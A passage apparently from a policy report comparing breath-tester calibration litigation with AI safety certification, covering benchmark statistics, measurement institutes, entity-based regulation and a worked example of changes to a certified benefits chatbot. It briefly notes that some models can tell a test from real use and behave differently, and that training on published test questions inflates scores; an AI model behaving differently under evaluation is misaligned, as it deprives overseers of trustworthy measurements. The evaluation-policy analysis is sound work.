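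### What the lawsuits can support

New Jersey's justices had to decide whether prosecutors could use the Alcotest's results, and English judges had to decide whether a device was still covered by its approval order. Neither had to decide whether the instruments made the roads safer.

This affected which errors they tolerated. New Jersey's rounding, its use of the lowest reading and its fuel cell correction all favour the driver. Each lets some drivers over the limit go free, which is reasonable in a criminal case because convicting an innocent driver is the worse mistake. Safety certification has to err the other way, because missing a dangerous answer is the worse mistake.

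Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer on 2 percent of attempts, and each attempt is independent. A certifier who copied the Alcotest's method, asking each question four times and keeping the safest answer, would almost never see a failure. Keeping the worst of the four answers instead would record failures on nearly 8 percent of questions (1 − 0.98⁴), which is closer to what a persistent attacker would find.

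The lawsuits are also a biased sample of the faults. Drivers have a reason to sue over readings that are too high but not over readings that are too low, so the record contains few cases in which a drunk driver went free because of a low reading. A lack of funding narrowed the sample further, since New Jersey's Alcotest 9510 was not fully examined because nobody would pay for the defence experts.

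The litigation record is therefore good evidence that particular faults can happen and last for years, but it doesn't reliably show how often they do. Lawyers pick the worst examples, so the typical instrument was probably more reliable than the cases suggest. But the cases also leave out faults that nobody could afford to litigate, which makes the instruments look more reliable than they were. This evidence is enough to justify some outside checking in AI certification, but not to determine how much of it a government should pay for.

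### Nothing to calibrate against

Both sides in a breath-test dispute could usually agree on the correct reading, at least for a reference sample, because a solution of known strength has the same concentration whichever instrument measures it. Minnesota's bureau could recalculate its control tests because it knew, or believed it knew, what was in each cylinder.

AI certifiers have no reference sample for "safe" like the alcohol samples used to check breath testers. They can collect dangerous requests, but competent people will disagree in judging whether an answer to one of them is safe. In chemistry, for example, the same procedure may produce a useful material or a harmful one, so a refusal can be as wrong as an answer.

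Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, tried to measure this with the US government. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the resulting test, DualChem, which has 600 questions selected by experts and checked by reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which were generally about 50 percent accurate, and the best reached about 67 percent. The models' ratings of how serious a question was differed significantly from the experts'. Even when a model recognised a question as possibly dangerous, it usually answered. The researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

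In these AI tests, expert opinion serves as the reference standard, as a gas cylinder does in a breath test. It is a reasonable substitute, but a different panel might set different values, and no physical measurement could settle the difference. A drift test uses the approved system's own scores as its baseline, so it can show that the system has changed since approval but not that it was safe when approved.

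A reference sample for AI is also easy to spoil. Publishing the concentration of the Alcotest's control solution, 0.10 percent, does no harm because the device cannot learn from it. But if a developer trains a model on published test questions, by accident or on purpose, the scores overstate what the model can do. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of global policy, told FedScoop that it was therefore essential to keep DualChem's data from the models.

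Others want the tests to be open. Taylor (2026) argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that powerful systems need consistent verification against public, interpretable safety benchmarks. Taylor established the government centre that worked with Scale and now runs a company, Axiomatic AI. The argument has force because outsiders must trust whoever holds a secret test, as Massachusetts drivers had to trust the Office of Alcohol Testing. Publishing the method and some sample questions while keeping the rest secret would partly address both concerns.

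Breath testers are also easier to judge because they produce one number with a legal limit, whereas a model's score summarises thousands of different behaviours. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* describes two reasoning tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83 percent. On word problems about simple tables, the models answered a given question fairly consistently but did much better on some questions than on others. On questions about whether an argument was logically valid, their answers to the same question varied more.

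Two models with the same 17 percent failure rate can call for different responses from a certifier. At one extreme, a model always fails the same 17 questions in 100, and the certifier may be able to find what they have in common and exclude that subject from the certificate. At the other, a model has a 17 percent chance of failing each question, so no exclusion would help. Some models can also tell a test from real use and behave differently, which a breath tester cannot do.

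### What measurement institutes have achieved

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says current approaches to measuring AI risk generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes physical measurement for the hardware, including the amount of computing, and methods closer to psychological testing for behaviour such as scheming. That division seems right, and it implies that an AI certificate will look more like a psychologist's assessment than a calibration record.

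NIST, the US agency behind the traceable thermometers in New Jersey, has made its clearest progress in statistics. It distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a test from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. NIST tried its methods on 22 leading models and three common tests, and found that some pairs of models may differ significantly on the test questions but not on the wider population.

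The model that always fails the same 17 questions shows how large the gap can be. Repeating the test will give 83 percent every time, so the uncertainty about those 100 questions is zero. If the questions are a random sample of what users might ask, the uncertainty about everything else is much larger:

standard error = √(0.83 × 0.17 / 100) ≈ 0.038

The true rate could plausibly be about 7 points higher or lower. A certificate is a claim about how the system will handle users' questions, so the certifier needs the wider range. That range narrows only with new questions, not with repeated runs of the same ones.

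Institutes from several countries have begun to agree on procedure. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) has ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. In July 2026 it completed its first shared guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Under the guidance, evaluators should define what they are measuring before they start, score every model by the same criteria, and compare machine grading with human judgement on a representative sample. They should also record each change they make to their prompts while trying to get the best performance from a model. A similar rule would have been useful in Massachusetts, where scientists retested breath-testing instruments that had failed and hid the failures.

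The guidance's exclusions matter at least as much for certification as what it covers. It mostly covers tests of what a model can do, which was a sensible place to start because right answers are easier to define for those tests. It leaves out tests of how likely a model is to behave in a given way, attempts to break its safeguards, and even automated refusal tests. It also leaves out the interpretation of results, so it sets no pass mark like the permitted errors that OIML publishes for breath testers.

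NIST is working on one of the missing subjects. On 24 November 2026 it published a draft on measuring "uplift", meaning how much an AI system adds to what a person could already do, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments until 22 February. (SI stands for super intelligence, a term the agency now uses in place of AI.)

Testing whole systems is less advanced. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reported that the network's members agreed that evaluators should test systems as well as models but had not settled how. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) addresses this question because users deal with applications built on a model, not with the model alone. Any certificate that covers a system's instructions and filters depends on how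 evaluators test the whole system.

Sealed tests are the closest AI equivalent so far to the controlled reference samples used to check breath testers. In NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), developers can volunteer their models to be tested on unseen data and scored by a common method. Its first tasks involve quantum dots, genomics data and events in videos, and all have answers that can be checked. Extending the programme to safety would again raise the question of who decides which answers are correct.

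Britain has given the work on AI measurement to its national measurement institute, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL). The contract notice puts the cost of a new Centre for AI Measurement at £10.5 million before tax over four years from April 2026 (Find a Tender, 2026). According to NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*, the centre will work on how to test and monitor AI systems, including how to define what is being measured. Breath testing had that definition from the start, because alcohol was already a known substance.

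### Certifying the model or overseeing the developer

If models change weekly and nobody can fully measure their safety, a government might do better to supervise the companies that make them. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make the fullest case for this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. They propose rules triggered by a developer's size, for example spending of more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development, rather than by a model's properties.

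Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument bears on certification because a rule that attaches duties to each new model has to define "new". A definition that covers every minor change to the weights or the surrounding software is unworkable, but a looser one may miss the changes that matter, because nobody knows in advance which technical features create the risk. They avoid the need for a definition by proposing that developers report at regular intervals on any major new capability or dangerous tendency in the systems they are training, storing or running. Developers would also report any major decision likely to add substantial capability or risk, whether they called the result a new model, an update or something else.

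AI has been compared with banking and pharmaceuticals. Regulators can approve a drug because the company's later conduct does not normally make it riskier once it has left the factory. They supervise a bank because its products can become dangerous overnight if its internal processes fail. By this reasoning, a hosted AI model resembles the bank. A breath tester falls between the two, because the manufacturer ships it like a drug but the state keeps recalibrating it and installing new firmware.

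Overseeing the developer also covers risks that certifying a model would not. A company might let a foreign government steal its research, fail to vet an employee who sabotages its safety systems, or use a powerful model internally without releasing it. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a rule triggered by dangerous properties would give developers a reason not to look for them. The breath-test record supports this, since Minnesota's staff knew about the 240 fault for years before a court learned of it.

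The case for regulating models starts from the fact that harm comes from a particular system, which a regulator can stop before its release. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests rules tied to computing power, including risk assessments, advance approvals and controls at the point of release. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains why training compute is an attractive trigger for regulation. It correlates strongly with capability for a given type of model, is relatively easy to define and verify, and automatically exempts small developers because large training runs are expensive.

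The correlation between training compute and capability has weakened. Caputo (2025) points to growing evidence that developers are moving away from enlarging the first stage of training, with serious consequences for rules that assumed this growth would continue. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many larger ones in mathematics and coding and almost certainly fell below the usual compute threshold. They also list questions that a compute rule must settle, including whether repeated work counts twice when a training run fails and restarts from a saved copy, and whether the computing used to generate artificial training data counts.

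These are good objections to using compute as a trigger, but they do not weaken the case for checking a model before release. Supervising a company works only if the supervisor can require something. According to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, all three leading developers have retreated from their safety promises, or found ways around them, within about two years, and no outside standard stopped them. ARI also complains that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how strict the requirements should be, from disclosure to something like nuclear licensing. If only disclosure were required, a regulator would learn about a bad update from a report, possibly after release.

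Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two objections to their proposal. The first is that a company might split itself into pieces to stay under the spending limit. They reply that courts and banking regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that so few firms are at the frontier that an attempt would be obvious. The second, harder objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to small firms. They concede that they have no very good answer for systems behind the frontier, though they think supervision of the largest developers would still be necessary.

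They also exclude systems built for one task, such as processing insurance claims. Much of the disagreement disappears once that is clear. A government worried that a large company may create something catastrophic learns more from supervising the company, including what it does before any release. A benefits office deciding whether it can rely on a particular system this month needs evidence about that system. Britain's scheme for breath testers both accredits the factory and tests the instrument.

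### Five changes to one certified model

Suppose a company gets a certificate in January for a chatbot that answers the public's questions about welfare benefits. The certificate identifies the weights, the instructions, the filter and the number of digits kept for each weight. It also records that the chatbot correctly answered 96 percent of 1,000 benefits questions, where the pass mark was 95 percent, and refused 98 percent of 1,000 dangerous requests, where the pass mark was 97 percent.

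Five changes follow:

- In February the company edits the instructions to make answers shorter. Correct answers fall to 93 percent.
- In March it patches the filter to stop a new way of evading it. Refusals rise to 99 percent, and correct answers stay the same.
- In April a city council fine-tunes its own copy on past decisions, so that the copy recommends whether to grant a claim. The copy's refusals fall to 85 percent.
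- In May the company serves a compressed version, with fewer digits for each weight. Correct answers measure 95.5 percent, and refusals stay the same.
- In June it trains a successor from scratch under the same name. The successor scores 97 percent on correct answers and 98 on refusals.

The table treats each change as a separate alteration to January's system. The compute threshold, one third of the compute used in the original training, comes from the European Commission. The company has a predetermined change plan that covers compression, filter patches and edits to the instructions. The company may release one of these changes only after showing that neither score has fallen more than 2 points below January's.

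| Change | Description no longer fits | Certified property lost | Compute threshold crossed | Use changed | Under the change plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited instructions | Void | Void | Valid | Valid | Company may not release it |
| Patched filter | Void | Valid | Valid | Valid | Allowed |
| Customer's fine-tune | Void for the council's copy | Void for the council's copy | Valid | Void for the council's copy | New approval needed |
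| Compressed version | Void | Valid | Valid | Valid | Allowed |
| Retraining | Void | Valid | Void | Valid | New approval needed |

Under the exact description, every change voids the certificate, including the patch that made the chatbot safer. If the certificate had named only the product, it would have stayed valid through every change the company made. The compute threshold does worst here. It leaves the certificate valid after the two changes that lowered a score below its pass mark and voids it only for the successor, which met both pass marks.

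The certified-property rule gives sensible results for the first four changes, but only if somebody runs the tests. Its result for the successor is less reassuring, because an entirely new model inherits the certificate by passing two tests, neither of which would detect flattery of users or malicious advice on other subjects.

Under the plan, the company tests the February edit before release, finds that it fails, and keeps serving January's version with a valid certificate. Under the property rule, the certificate lapses, but the public may already be getting the worse answers unless the rule also requires testing before release.

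The compressed version only just passes. Its score is half a point lower, and the company must also allow for chance:

standard error = √[(0.96 × 0.04 + 0.955 × 0.045) / 1,000] ≈ 0.0090

Half a point plus 1.645 standard errors is 1.98 points, just inside the 2-point margin. With 900 prompts, the version would have failed. Customers probably wouldn't notice the compression without an identity test, so the company's own record of the change matters more here than for the other four.

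The council's copy is the hardest to deal with, because the company holds the certificate but did not make the change. If the council runs the copy on its own servers, the March patch won't reach it unless somebody installs it there. Supervising the developer would not help much either. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, the company would report major decisions such as the June retraining, but only if the company were large enough to be covered. The council spends far less than $1 billion a year on AI development, so it would not have to report anything, even though its copy had lost the most refusals and was now helping to decide people's claims.
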